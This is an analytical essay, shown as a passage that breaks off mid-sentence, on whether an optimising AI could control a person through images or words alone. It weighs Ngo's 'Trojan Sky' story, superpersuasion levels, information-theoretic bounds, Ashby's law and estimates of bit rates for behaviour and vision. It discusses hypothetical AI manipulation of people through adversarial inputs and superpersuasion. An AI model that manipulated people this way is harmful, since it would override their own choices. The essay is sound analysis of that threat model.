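# Possible inputs versus possible human actions: a counting objection to AI mind control

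## What is the objection, and where does it come from?

The counting objection is an argument about how far an artificial intelligence could control a person using only sights and sounds. Suppose a very capable system can put images on a screen or words in a headset, but has no other means of influencing the viewer, such as drugs, electrodes, payment or punishment. Some people worry that a sufficiently intelligent system could find a picture or phrase that makes the viewer do whatever the system is aiming at. Sceptics reply that a person could act in vastly more ways than there are things to show them, so most ways of acting have no picture or phrase that leads to them, and no system could find one, however intelligent it was.

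An *optimiser* is any system that searches for the option that does best by some measure. A video app that picks the next clip to keep somebody watching is a modest example. An *input* is one complete sensory presentation, such as a text message, a poster or a film. A ten-minute film is a single input, even though it may contain 14,400 frames, and a longer film gives the optimiser more to vary.

An *action sequence* is what a person actually does over a stated period. For example, between eight and nine on Tuesday, Ana makes coffee, misses her bus and walks to work. A *policy* is a rule that gives a response to every situation she might meet, including those that never come up. Ana's policy might be to take the bus if it arrives, walk if it doesn't, and go home if it snows. On Tuesday, an onlooker sees only the walking part. The difference matters for counting because the number of policies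 grows much faster than the number of action sequences. Someone with two possible responses to each of ten situations has 2^10 = 1,024 possible policies, but if only one of those situations arises that day, an onlooker will see one of two behaviours.

A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as the result of a fair coin toss. With n bits you can distinguish 2^n options, so the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions can identify one object among slightly more than a million.

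An *adversarial input* is one that someone has optimised to make a perceiving system respond in a way its designer or owner would not want. Spam worded to get past a mail filter is a common example. AI researchers mostly use the term for images altered slightly so that an image-recognition program mislabels them. The dispute here is over whether comparable inputs exist for people and, if so, how much an attacker could do with them.

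### The sky in "Trojan Sky"

The objection in this form comes from the comments under "Trojan Sky", a story Richard Ngo posted on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk at length. The podcast Manifold introduces Ngo as an independent AI researcher and philosopher, formerly of OpenAI's governance team, where he worked on forecasting the capabilities and risks of advanced AI.

The story's villagers live in a ruined world and learn from infancy never to look at the night sky. Patterns in the sky, and on the skins of animals called screensnakes, turn people into "glitchers", who cannot speak, move clumsily, and convert others with their moans and hand movements. Someone who spends a minute under a glitcher's spell has even odds of becoming one. The narrator survives at least five minutes of exposure to a screensnake, concludes that he is immune, and goes to work for an old man who studies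 glitchers and also believes himself immune. In fact, the attack has turned both men into a subtler kind of glitcher. They can talk and reason normally, but they spend their days on research that would create more glitchers. Ngo said in the comments that he pictured the "stars" as a network of satellites forming one screen across the sky and playing a video that infects anyone who looks.

One commenter first doubted that such an attack was possible, then decided that vision probably has enough bandwidth for it. When another reader asked for the reasoning, the commenter cited a "random estimate" found online that the visual system transfers about 8 megabits per second. They treated this as an upper limit on how many bits of control an attacker could exercise. They also argued that brains are programmable enough for a programmer to work out mentally what a computer will do, that artificial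 neural networks have adversarial inputs, and that advertising already manipulates people fairly reliably. From this, they concluded that some possible sequence of images should get a viewer's neurons working together on a new pattern of behaviour, though behaviour far outside the human norm might take a lot of images, perhaps minutes of them.

If the 8-megabit figure is right, one second of vision can take any of 2^8,000,000 forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Five minutes would carry 2.4 billion bits.

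A sceptical commenter conceded that humans are in principle at least as programmable as a computer, but argued that this means there are "vastly more courses of action than possible vision inputs". So even if adversarial inputs for humans exist, and the number of possible inputs is very large, it does not follow that there is one for each thing a manipulator might want done.

### The argument in steps

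The sceptic spent about two sentences on this. A fuller version starts with one particular person, in one particular state of mind and set of surroundings, over a stated period, and then goes:

1. The optimiser affects the person only by choosing one input from those available.
2. Given the person and the circumstances, each input leads to one course of action.
3. The possible courses of action vastly outnumber the available inputs.
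4. So most courses of action follow from no available input.
5. To control someone's mind is to be able to bring about whichever course of action one chooses.
6. So an optimiser that can only choose inputs cannot control anyone's mind, however intelligent it is.

The step from the first three lines to the fourth is a counting argument. A vending machine with twelve buttons cannot offer thirteen products at one press each, and the proof uses the same reasoning and is hardly longer. It doesn't depend on how intelligent the optimiser is, because a cleverer optimiser gets better at finding the best button but does not increase the number of buttons.

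The problems are in the steps around the counting. Line 2 is an idealisation, because the same film shown twice to the same person in the same mood might not lead to exactly the same actions. A more careful version would have each input lead to a probability for each course of action. Line 3 depends on whether a "course of action" is a policy or a sequence of actions, and the sceptic did not choose between them. The comparison with a programmable computer suggests policies, because a program is a rule covering every case it might meet, but the phrase itself sounds more like a sequence of actions. It is much easier to show that policies outnumber inputs than to show that action sequences do. Line 5 defines mind control in a way that someone worried about it may not accept.

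### The sceptic's other reasons

The same comment contained several other reasons for doubt, and they are easy to run together with the counting.

One argument was that an adversarial input for humans would probably not affect different people in the same way, or even the same person from another angle or in another mood. This is a serious problem for the satellites in Ngo's story, which have to play one video to everybody, but less of a problem for an optimiser that has closely studied a single target. The counting objection doesn't rely on these differences, and it applies even to an optimiser that knows its target perfectly.

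The sceptic also pointed out that nobody has found adversarial inputs of this kind for humans. The sceptic argued that we would know if we had, because we can measure how alike two images are without relying on human judgement, for example by comparing them pixel by pixel. Every easily confused image the sceptic had come across was also measurably similar to the thing people confuse it with. This is evidence about what people have found so far. Somebody could still discover a real example, but that would not change the arithmetic.

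A further reason, more closely connected to the counting, is that vision seems to influence behaviour through a stage of recognition, in which the brain concludes "it looks like X", and far less information gets through that stage than enters the eye. On this account, an advertisement has much the same kind of effect as watching its contents happen in real life. Grayson Chao had made a related point in the thread, using a distinction from computer security between the *data plane* (the material a system works on) and the *control plane* (the instructions that decide what it does). Advertising supplies material, which the brain handles in its own way and for its own purposes, while Ngo's screensnakes would have to reach the instructions. The recognition claim needs evidence from studies of the brain, but if it is true it greatly strengthens the counting objection. Two images that both register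 as "a snake on the floor" would then have nearly the same effect, so the number of inputs that make a difference would be the number of distinct recognitions, which is far below the number of pixel patterns.

Last, the sceptic doubted that an adversarial input could take over much high-level thinking, and so doubted that it could produce anything as complicated as converting other people. Counting cannot support this doubt, because it limits how many behaviours inputs can produce but doesn't identify which ones, so converting others could be among them.

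The commenter who had made the bandwidth estimate replied that the story required only something like "crash your brain and go on to crash as many others as possible", not control over arbitrary behaviour. This commenter offered cults as the closest real-life parallel. The sceptic thought cults were a poor comparison because a cult can watch how a member behaves and respond, and it controls far more of what the member perceives, over a much longer time, than any single image could.

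Another commenter proposed a reading of the story that bears more directly on the counting. They suggested that the attack plants only an interest in glitchers and the narrator uses his own intelligence to work out the rest, so the attack doesn't have to transmit all of his later behaviour. Ngo replied that this was almost exactly what he had intended. The story therefore contained a way round the objection before anyone had raised it, provided that a brief image can plant an interest at all, which is a large assumption.

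### Four meanings of "mind control"

Much of the disagreement in that thread comes from people using "mind control" to mean different feats. There are at least four, and comparing inputs with courses of action gives a different result for each.

**Producing any behaviour at all.** This is the sense in line 5 of the argument. A 2026 post called "Levels of superpersuasion" ranks persuasive ability in five levels, starting with a system less convincing than a reasonably good salesman. The fifth is "arbitrary behavioural control", in which the system makes a noise like a dial-up modem and the listener's arm moves one inch to the left, then it makes another noise and the listener picks up an axe and starts swinging. The case for this being possible is that, for any action a body can perform, some brain state must exist that would lead to it. The optimiser would have to work out what that state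 is and bring it about with text or sound alone.

The author would be very surprised if anyone could, and one of the reasons given is close kin to the counting objection. Superior intelligence does not always make up for limits on input and output. A chess program far beyond any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces, and by the same token a system that can say only 500 words may struggle to talk an ordinary person into murder. The author sees the limit as running in both directions: the system has to get enough information out of a person to model them, and then get enough back in to steer them. The counting objection concerns only what goes in. (The other reasons in the post are that brains may be as hard to predict as the weather, and that simulating one may take too much computation.)

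The post opens with a remark by the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that even the greatest intelligence in the universe could not "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself". His claim resembles the counting objection, but it rests on what words do to people ("Words don't work that way") rather than on how many inputs are possible. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10^47 strings of ten words, enough to carry some 156 bits, and Caplan names only one outcome, so there are more than enough strings. He may well be right that none of them would make him kill himself, but comparing the number of strings with the number of outcomes cannot show this.

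**Installing a chosen goal.** The optimiser gives someone a new goal and lets them work out how to pursue it. Ngo's narrator is a fictional example. People sometimes do this without any technology. The third level in the superpersuasion post is the charismatic leader who can get people to devote their lives to a cause they would not otherwise have taken up. The author warns that such success depends heavily on circumstances. Rasputin's hold over the Russian imperial couple, for example, owed much to their belief that he could heal their son. Goals that fit into a sentence are far fewer than the action sequences that might serve them, so a shortage of inputs is a much less obvious obstacle here, and the harder part is getting the person to adopt the goal.

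Breaking something usually takes less precision than steering it, and an ordinary glitcher, twitching and unable to speak, is mostly a broken person. The superpersuasion post cites experiments in which researchers triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, though they had to insert light-sensitive proteins into the brain and shine light directly on it, which is much more direct than showing somebody a picture. The author suspects that causing a seizure is much easier than producing a coherent action, such as walking somewhere and picking something up. An attacker who wants only disruption needs just one input that works, so a large menu adds little. This reasoning doesn't extend to the glitchers' habit of converting others, which is an organised behaviour.

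Advertisers shift the odds of a choice. If a campaign raises the chance that a buyer picks a Ford over a Toyota from 50 to 60 per cent, the buyer is still free to pick the Toyota. The buyer has only two options, and an advertising agency can choose from more than two posters, so the inputs outnumber the actions and the counting objection does not apply.

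## What does comparing the numbers of inputs and actions prove?

The counting step in the objection is correct. If we consider one person in one state of mind and one set of surroundings, and assume for now that chance plays no part in what she does, then her behaviour is a *function* of the input, meaning that each input leads to exactly one action sequence. N available inputs can therefore lead to at most N different behaviours, just as the vending machine's twelve buttons can select at most twelve products. The behaviours that some input leads to make up the *reachable set*. If the person has M conceivable ways to behave, and M is larger than N, then by the pigeonhole principle at least M − N of them are outside the reachable set.

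For a small case, suppose Ana is at home for the evening and an app can show her one of four video clips. Four yes-or-no choices describe what she does next, which makes 2^4 = 16 possible evenings. Her page might look like this:

| Clip | Cooks | Phones her sister | Goes for a run | Gives money to an appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storm warning | yes | no | no | no |
| Family reunion | yes | yes | no | no |
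| Marathon highlights | no | no | yes | no |
| Flood appeal | yes | yes | no | yes |

Four evenings are reachable and twelve are not. Picking a clip is a choice worth 2 bits, while specifying an evening takes 4.

### Noise and hidden moods

Real people are less predictable than this. Ana might go running after the marathon clip seven times out of ten. Each clip then has a probability of leading to each of the sixteen possible evenings, and if none is zero, every evening is "reachable" in the weak sense that it might happen. This doesn't help a manipulator, who needs some reliability.

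The number of clips still limits how many evenings they can reliably produce. For any one clip, the probabilities of the possible evenings add up to 1, so a clip can make at most one evening more likely than not, and four clips can do this for at most four evenings.

The app is also limited in how reliably it can bring about a chosen evening. Suppose someone draws one of the sixteen evenings at random, and the app plays whichever clip gives that evening its best chance. Averaged over many draws, the app succeeds at most a quarter of the time. For any evening, the best clip's chance of producing it is at most the sum of all four clips' chances. Each clip's chances across the sixteen evenings add up to 1, so the sixteen best chances add up to at most 4, and their average is at most 4/16. An app that always played the same clip would average 1/16. With N inputs and M actions, the limit is N/M.

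Ana's mood may also matter, and the app may have no way to detect it. If she has two moods, each with its own page, an onlooker could see up to eight different evenings over a month, but the app has no more control than before, because it chooses only the clip. A clip that sends her running when she is cheerful and to bed when she is gloomy works like a noisy clip for an app that can't detect her mood, so the same limits apply. An app that could detect it would do better, but within either mood it would still have only four clips to choose from.

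### What the count leaves open

The count shows that at least twelve evenings are missing from Ana's page, but not which ones. There are 16^4 = 65,536 ways to fill in the page, and the argument applies equally to all of them. If only four of the sixteen evenings would harm Ana, those could be exactly the four that the app can produce.

A fraudster has an even easier task. He wants Ana's money and doesn't care whether she also cooks, so eight of the sixteen evenings suit him equally well. He needs only one line that ends in "yes", and the flood appeal on the page above gives him one.

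People's responses to inputs are not assigned at random. Flood appeals lead to donations because their makers designed them to, and because Ana cares about people who have lost their homes. The objection might work if harmful behaviours were scattered at random among all the others. If somebody filled in Ana's page by rolling a sixteen-sided die for each clip, a given evening would appear on it only about 23 per cent of the time, and with billions of possible actions instead of sixteen, the chance would be tiny.

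Counting doesn't help the other side much either. Even if there are more inputs than actions, some actions may be unreachable, because many inputs may have the same effect. Ana may respond identically to a million different clips of rain. Even with the die, sixteen clips would on average produce only about ten of the sixteen evenings, and would produce all sixteen only about once in 880,000 tries. So the bandwidth estimate from the "Trojan Sky" thread does not by itself show that one second of vision can produce even seventeen different behaviours.

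### Wentworth's theorem

John Wentworth, who works on the mathematics of agents and optimisation, has given a more general version of the limit that allows for noise and for any number of steps between the screen and the behaviour. It uses *bits of optimisation*, which measure how far an optimiser shifts the probabilities of outcomes from the *reference distribution*, the probabilities when no optimiser is choosing.

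Wentworth gives the example of a marble that could be in any of sixteen slots in a box. Somebody tips the box on its side and shakes it, and the marble ends up in one of the four lowest slots. The possibilities have halved twice, so this is two bits of optimisation. The general measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. To calculate it, we divide each outcome's probability with the optimiser by its probability without, and take the logarithm to base 2. We then average these logarithms, weighting each by the outcome's probability with the optimiser. Each of the marble's four slots goes from a probability of 1/16 to 1/4, a fourfold increase, and the logarithm of 4 is 2.

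The theorem concerns two versions of the world, one in which the optimiser chooses the input X and one in which X comes from the reference distribution. Everything after X works by the same rules in both, so a given input has the same chance of leading to a given later event Y. D(X) is the divergence between the two versions' distributions of X, D(Y) is the divergence for Y, and D(X, Y) is the divergence for X and Y jointly. The theorem is that D(Y) is never larger than D(X), which means that bits of optimisation cannot grow with distance from the optimiser.

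The proof splits D(X, Y) in two ways, using what mathematicians call the chain rule:

D(X, Y) = D(X) + D(Y given X)

D(X, Y) = D(Y) + D(X given Y)

In the first line, D(Y given X) is zero because Y responds to X in the same way in both versions, so D(X, Y) equals D(X). In the second line, D(X given Y) cannot be negative because no divergence can be, so D(X, Y) is at least D(Y). Therefore, D(X) is at least D(Y).

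Ana's clips show how bits can be lost between the screen and her actions. Suppose that without an optimiser each clip has a one-in-four chance of playing, and that the optimiser always plays the marathon. Raising the marathon's probability from 1/4 to 1 is two bits of optimisation at the screen. On Ana's page each clip leads to a different evening, so the probability that she goes running also rises from 1/4 to 1, and neither bit is lost. If the storm warning also sent her running, that probability would already be 1/2 without the optimiser, and one of the two bits would be lost.

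### How new it is, and what it assumes

The inequality, which information theorists call the data-processing inequality, is much older than Wentworth's post. A reviewer pointed out that it is in Cover and Thomas's standard textbook on information theory, and Wentworth replied that he had suspected someone had already shown it. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (2025) proves it among other "well known results". The inequality is also closely related to the second law of thermodynamics. According to *Data processing makes POVMs coarser and observational entropies larger* (2022), the divergence between two distributions never increases along a chain of this kind, though the disorder of a single distribution can go up or down.

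The reviewer also thought Wentworth had left out an assumption. *Abstract Markov Random Fields* (2024) gives the usual assumptions, which are that the events in both versions form a *Markov chain*, where each link depends only on the one before it, and that the probabilities of passing from link to link are the same in both. Some arrows in Wentworth's diagram ran from later layers to earlier ones. This could matter because the order of the links affects whether bits increase along the chain. For example, a blurry film of Ana's evening carries fewer bits than the evening itself, so if the film comes before the evening in the chain, the bits increase from one link to the next. Wentworth thought the order shouldn't matter, because a chain with all its arrows reversed is still a chain. That's true, but the probabilities of passing from link to link are then generally no longer the same in the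 two versions, so I would say the reviewer's objection holds.

For a person who watches one film and then acts, the order of events is plain and the problem does not arise.

Another of the reviewer's worries looks more threatening here. The optimiser might change another agent's inner workings so that the agent no longer responds as it used to, which is what mind control is supposed to do. But the changed mind can be one of the links in the chain. The rules that determine how a film changes Ana's present brain are the same no matter who picked the film.

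### A random message

Manipulators usually want one particular outcome, and a simpler inequality is more useful for that case. Suppose there are 2^n possible inputs and one of them produces outcome Y with probability p. An input chosen uniformly at random has a 1/2^n chance of being that one. The other inputs can't reduce the total chance of Y, so a random input produces Y with probability at least p/2^n.

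Conversely, if a random input produces Y with probability q, then no input can produce Y with a probability above 2^n × q.

A ten-word message from a vocabulary of 16,384 (2^14) words carries 14 bits per word, or 140 bits in total. If some such message were certain to make Ana give away her savings, then ten random words would make her do it with a probability of at least 1 in 2^140, or about 1 in 1.4 × 10^42. No experiment could distinguish so small a probability from zero, so observing how people react to random words can never rule out such a message.

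The bound does rule out some targets. Suppose Ana reads a message and then writes down a list of 200 heads and tails. There are 2^200 possible lists, and their chances after a random message add up to 1, so some list must have a chance of 2^-200 or less. No ten-word message can raise that list's chance above 2^-60, which is about one in a billion billion. (A list of 200 heads is a different matter, because ten random words will very occasionally spell out the instruction to write it.)

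Wentworth's theorem gives a weaker result when an input is unreliable, because it averages over outcomes. If the best ten-word message works half the time, his theorem implies only that a random message works with probability at least about 2^-282, whereas the simple argument gives 2^-141. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) surveys a family of divergences, each with a number called its order. Both bounds follow from members of this family. Wentworth's uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has order 1. The divergence of order infinity depends only on the outcome whose probability has grown by the largest factor, and the data-processing inequality holds for it too. Applying that inequality to a choice among 2^n equally likely inputs gives the simple argument's bound of p/2^n.

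A commenter on Wentworth's post applied the idea to an online game. The game accepts about 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second, each a key pressed or not pressed, and you have an hour to make something absurd happen, such as every character falling over dead at once. The commenter concluded that whatever you can make happen must already have had a probability of at least 1 in 2^(10,000 × 3,600). An hour of input is 36 million bits, so the denominator has almost 11 million digits.

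### Random compared with what?

Other commenters objected that the game example assumes random key presses in the absence of a player, when a game left alone receives none. Against that baseline, any key press has zero probability, so the divergence is infinite and the theorem sets no limit. One critic added that the random baseline makes the result trivial, because if every choice open to me had some chance p of happening without me, then whatever I bring about had at least that chance too. Another commenter suggested a baseline between the two, a player who presses keys out of habit, which one might model from the statistics of real players. A defender of the theorem said that where the baseline comes from was outside the scope of Wentworth's work at the time.

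The proof works for any baseline, but the choice of baseline changes what the number means. For a person at a screen, at least two baselines are sensible.

One is random input. This covers every possible input, including patterns nobody has ever seen, but it gives very loose limits. Almost all random images look like static, and we can infer little about the effect of a carefully designed image from how Ana behaves after a minute of static.

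The other choice is ordinary viewing or reading. If an input turns up with frequency r in ordinary life and produces Y with probability p, then Y must already happen with probability at least r × p. For example, the ten-word message "Please call your mother, she has been taken ill today" has a chance of 2^-140 as a string of random words. Suppose one ordinary message in ten million is exactly this one. Picking it then counts as about 23 bits of optimisation instead of 140, and any behaviour it reliably causes must already follow at least one ordinary message in ten million. This limit is far tighter, but it applies only to messages that people already receive. An image unlike anything in ordinary viewing has a frequency of zero or close to it, which makes the limit useless. People worried about "Trojan Sky" have such images in mind, so ordinary experience cannot reassure them.

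Whichever baseline you choose, the number of bits a target requires depends on how improbable the target is, not on how many actions exist. Van Erven and Harremoës give the exact price in a simple case. If you start with any distribution and force the outcome to fall within some set A, the divergence is the logarithm of 1 divided by A's original probability. It comes out the same at every order. If Ana phones her sister after one random clip in 32, making the call certain takes at least 5 bits. (It may take more, or no clip may manage it.)

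If we describe her evenings in more detail, recording which shoe she ties first and how many times she stirs the soup, the sixteen evenings become sixteen million, and the app can bring about almost none of them. The number of actions depends on how finely we choose to describe them. The phone call still needs 5 bits, because its probability doesn't change with the description.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed an earlier measure of optimisation that shows the same difference. It divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the number of possible outcomes, then converts the fraction to bits. Getting the second best of eight outcomes gives a fraction of one quarter, which is 2 bits. A later variant replaces the fraction with the default probability of doing at least as well. If one of the best two outcomes would have happened half the time anyway,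 getting the second best scores only 1 bit.

The original count is the special case in which all M actions are equally likely at baseline, so each has probability 1/M. N inputs can raise that probability to at most N/M, the same figure as in Ana's noisy case. The objection is decisive against someone who wants one exact sequence out of an astronomical number of equally likely ones, but a manipulator who wants a bank transfer has a much less specific goal.

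### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, has its own counting law. The psychiatrist Ashby (1956) introduced it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* with a game in which two players, D and R, use a table of letters. D, the disturbance, picks a row. R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, which R wants to keep the same whatever D does.

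Ashby concentrated on tables where no letter appears twice in the same column. To repeat an outcome in a new row, R has to switch to a column it hasn't yet used for that outcome. With c columns, R can get the same outcome in at most c rows, so r rows produce at least r/c different outcomes. With nine rows and three columns, there are at least three. The *law of requisite variety* is this limit on a logarithmic scale, where the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of D's moves minus the variety of R's.

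To apply it to Ana, let D be her mood, since *An Introduction to Cybernetics* counts a system's unknown starting state as part of the disturbance. Suppose she has sixteen possible moods, the app has four clips, and no clip leads to the same evening in two different moods. Each clip can then produce a given evening in at most one mood, so the app can bring about that evening in at most four of the sixteen moods, even if it always knows which mood she is in. To bring it about in every mood, the app would need at least as many clips as moods. The number of evenings she might have doesn't matter, so this is a different comparison from the one in the objection.

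The condition about repeats matters a great deal. A fire alarm gets people out of a building whether they are cheerful or gloomy, and one such input can replace many subtler ones. Ashby allowed for this with a version in which each outcome may appear k times in a column, which lowers the minimum variety by the logarithm of k. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn similarly argue that a controller does not always need at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, although people often quote the law as saying that it does. Their example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in quite a complex environment.

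Ashby remarked that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it only describes which arrangements of a table are possible. The tables themselves come from experiments. Similarly, no discovery about the brain could refute the pigeonhole argument, but we can learn what is on Ana's page only by studying people.

Ashby's boldest example was Hitler, whose control over Germany people commonly described as total. Ashby wrote that, by his law, this control "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that the future would have to test whether this was true. The figure is a reasonable measure of how many separate disturbances one man could deal with himself. But it is little comfort to anyone worried about dictators, since Hitler was dangerous because of how much other people did on his orders.

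### Finding an input that works

All of these results concern which inputs exist. Finding an effective one is a separate problem, and an optimiser's intelligence does matter there. Trying all 2^140 ten-word messages at a trillion a second would take more than 10^22 years, so a manipulator needs some way to predict which messages are worth considering.

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, studied how much computation such a search might take. In his model, a sender chooses which facts to disclose from a known set, so that the receiver's belief in some claim reaches a certain level. The receiver updates that belief by the rules of probability. A lawyer deciding which of 50 documents to present has 2^50 possible selections, over a quadrillion. The lawyer cannot choose by rating each document separately because, Wojtowicz writes, "each new fact casts every other fact in a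 new light".

Wojtowicz concludes that this problem is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is both in the class NP and *NP-hard*. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, so that the time needed doesn't grow too steeply as the problem gets larger. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, though nobody has proved it. Wojtowicz thinks this helps explain why persuasion works even when all the information is public, because a persuasive case is hard to put together but easy to follow once somebody else has done so.

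The printed proof has a gap. It translates a known NP-complete problem, exact cover, into a persuasion problem. The exact cover problem is to decide whether you can choose groups from a list so that everyone belongs to exactly one chosen group. The translated version requires only that everyone belongs to at least one chosen group and that nobody belongs to all of them. For example, Ana, Ben and Cleo can form three pairs. Choosing all three pairs meets the translated requirements, but no choice of pairs puts each person in exactly one.

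A different proof reaches the same conclusion. Suppose that each of the lawyer's documents rules out several damaging explanations and one favourable one. With suitable probabilities, the lawyer has to rule out all the damaging explanations using no more than a fixed number of documents. This is the set-cover problem, which is also NP-complete.

Even so, NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and a particular manipulator may face an easy one. Wojtowicz gives the example of a sender who has a set of separate random measurements and wants the receiver to believe that their average is high. The sender just reveals the high ones. His model also leaves out influences that don't work by giving the viewer facts to reason from, such as a pattern of flashing light, so we can't use it to judge how hard it would be to design the sky in Ngo's story.

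## Are there really more possible actions than possible inputs?

The sceptic in the "Trojan Sky" thread gave no figures for the claim that courses of action vastly outnumber visual inputs. Neuroscientists have estimated both quantities, and the answer depends on what we count as a course of action. It could be a sequence of deliberate actions, such as making coffee and walking to work, or every movement of Ana's body while she does these things. It could also be a policy, which includes what she would have done in other circumstances, such as if the bus had come. There are more possible films of ordinary length than deliberate action sequences in a whole lifetime, but more policies than possible films that a screen could show.

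The numbers are too big to compare directly, so it is easier to compare bits. Whichever side has more bits has more options.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for behaviour, roughly 10 bits per second. Zheng searched about a century of published work for measurements, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. For each task, the two Caltech neuroscientists estimated how many different things a person could have done in the time available, ignoring differences that didn't matter to the task.

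Typing is their main example. An expert types about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. A character of English carries only about one bit on average, so the expert produces about 10 bits per second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so a randomly chosen character would carry five or six bits, but English is very predictable. After "happy birthd", for example, the next letter is almost certain. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. This matches 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024.

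Slow fingers might explain the low rates, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats in which people take in information first and act later. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to study a cube that could have been in any of about 2^65 arrangements, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

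Some figures in their survey are higher: about 39 bits per second for speech, 28 to 45 for reading, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects in half-second glimpses. Other measurements are lower. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. From the accuracy of their responses, the researchers estimated that the mental processes that select and prioritise information can handle 3 to 4 bits per second. Ordinary people also type more slowly than the experts. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, which would be about 4 bits per second. Assuming 10 bits for every waking second is therefore fairly generous to the sceptic, whose objection depends on there being many possible actions.

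### The movements it leaves out

While Ana waits for her bus, she also keeps her balance, shifts her weight and blinks, and the estimate counts almost none of this. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and a colleague, Pruszynski, made the objection formally in a 2025 Comment. In their view, the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*

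However, Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks, calling the argument there "pretty airtight". Xie and Alanwar likewise use the figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, similarly explains that the 10 bits measure how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can settle each second. Someone solving a Rubik's cube may decide which face to turn only a few times a second. Each turn also involves grip, finger position and constant small corrections by touch, but these add nothing to the count because they serve a choice the solver has already made. Pressing a key harder also adds nothing, because the same letter appears. Jiang adds that the measurements can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the head. This doesn't affect the number of possible courses of action, because plans that Ana never carries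 out are not things she does.

We can still try to count the movements. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, offers a rough calculation using 14 groups of joints, each in one of ten positions, recorded ten times a second. Each choice among ten positions carries about 3.3 bits, so the total is about 465 bits per second. The company also says the body has more than 200 independent ways of moving, some controllable to within a degree. If we give each of 200 joints 180 positions and still record them ten times a second, we get about 15,000 bits per second. This figure overstates the range of movement, since many combinations are physically impossible.

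High-definition video takes about 5 million bits per second, according to The New York Times, which is still over 300 times as much as this detailed record of Ana's body. To match it, we would have to record every joint more than 3,000 times a second, far faster than muscles can move them. But the comparison also depends on how long the video and the movements last. A waking day of these movements comes to about 860 million bits, or nearly three minutes of video. The possible movements of one day would therefore outnumber the possible ten-second clips, but not the possible ten-minute films.

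Many of Ana's ankle movements depend on the pavement, so a film could hardly determine them in advance. But a manipulator who wants her to walk to the bank would have no reason to care about them.

### How much goes in through the eyes

The figure for inputs varies even more, because the visual system discards information at each stage. Zheng and Meister start with the *cones*, the cells that detect light in daytime vision. One cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about 6 million cones, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. They round this to 10^9 bits per second for the senses, about 100 million times the rate of deliberate behaviour.

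The eye sends much less than this to the brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and Zheng and Meister assume each fibre carries up to 50 electrical pulses a second, at about two bits per pulse. That gives a limit of about 100 million bits per second under very strong stimulation.

Under more natural conditions, the rate is lower still. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas while recording from the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each cell sent an average of 6 to 13 bits per second, depending on its type. A guinea pig retina has roughly 100,000 of these cells, which together send about 875,000 bits per second. A human eye has about ten times as many, so the researchers compared its output to that of an Ethernet connection, roughly 10^7 bits per second.

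The calculation treats the cells as independent, but neighbouring cells partly repeat one another, so the real total may be lower. However, Koch and colleagues note that random flicker produces higher rates than natural scenes do. An optimised image might look nothing like a natural scene, so the natural rate isn't a firm limit on what an attacker could send.

Multiplying the guinea pig's total by ten gives 8.75 million bits per second. That may well be the source of the 8 megabits that the commenter on "Trojan Sky" called a "random estimate", since the two figures are so close.

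Sound adds very little. Xie and Alanwar cite a table from the 1980s that gives vision 10^7 bits per second and hearing 10^5, and they warn that all such estimates are accurate only to within about a factor of ten. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, gives a lower figure of 10^6 bits per second leaving the retina and estimates that only 10^4 reach layer IV of the primary visual cortex, an early stage of the brain's visual processing.

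### Eighty years against 56 minutes

Suppose Ana lives for 80 years, is awake for 16 hours a day, and acts at the full 10 bits per second throughout. She would be awake for about 1.7 billion seconds, so her actions would total about 1.7 × 10^10 bits. A video at 5 million bits per second would reach that size in about 56 minutes.

There are therefore about as many possible 56-minute videos as there are deliberate lives Ana could lead. One second of video has as many possibilities as nearly nine of her waking days. At the commenter's rate of 8 megabits per second, five minutes under the sky in Ngo's story would have as many possibilities as more than eleven years of her life.

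This comparison of sizes doesn't show that any such video would work. The calculation would be the same even if every one of the 56-minute videos bored Ana and she went to bed.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact rate of behaviour. At 3 bits per second, the low end of Wu and colleagues' estimate, the video would last about 17 minutes. At 50, the highest figure in Zheng and Meister's survey, it would last less than five hours. The choice of where to count the input makes more difference:

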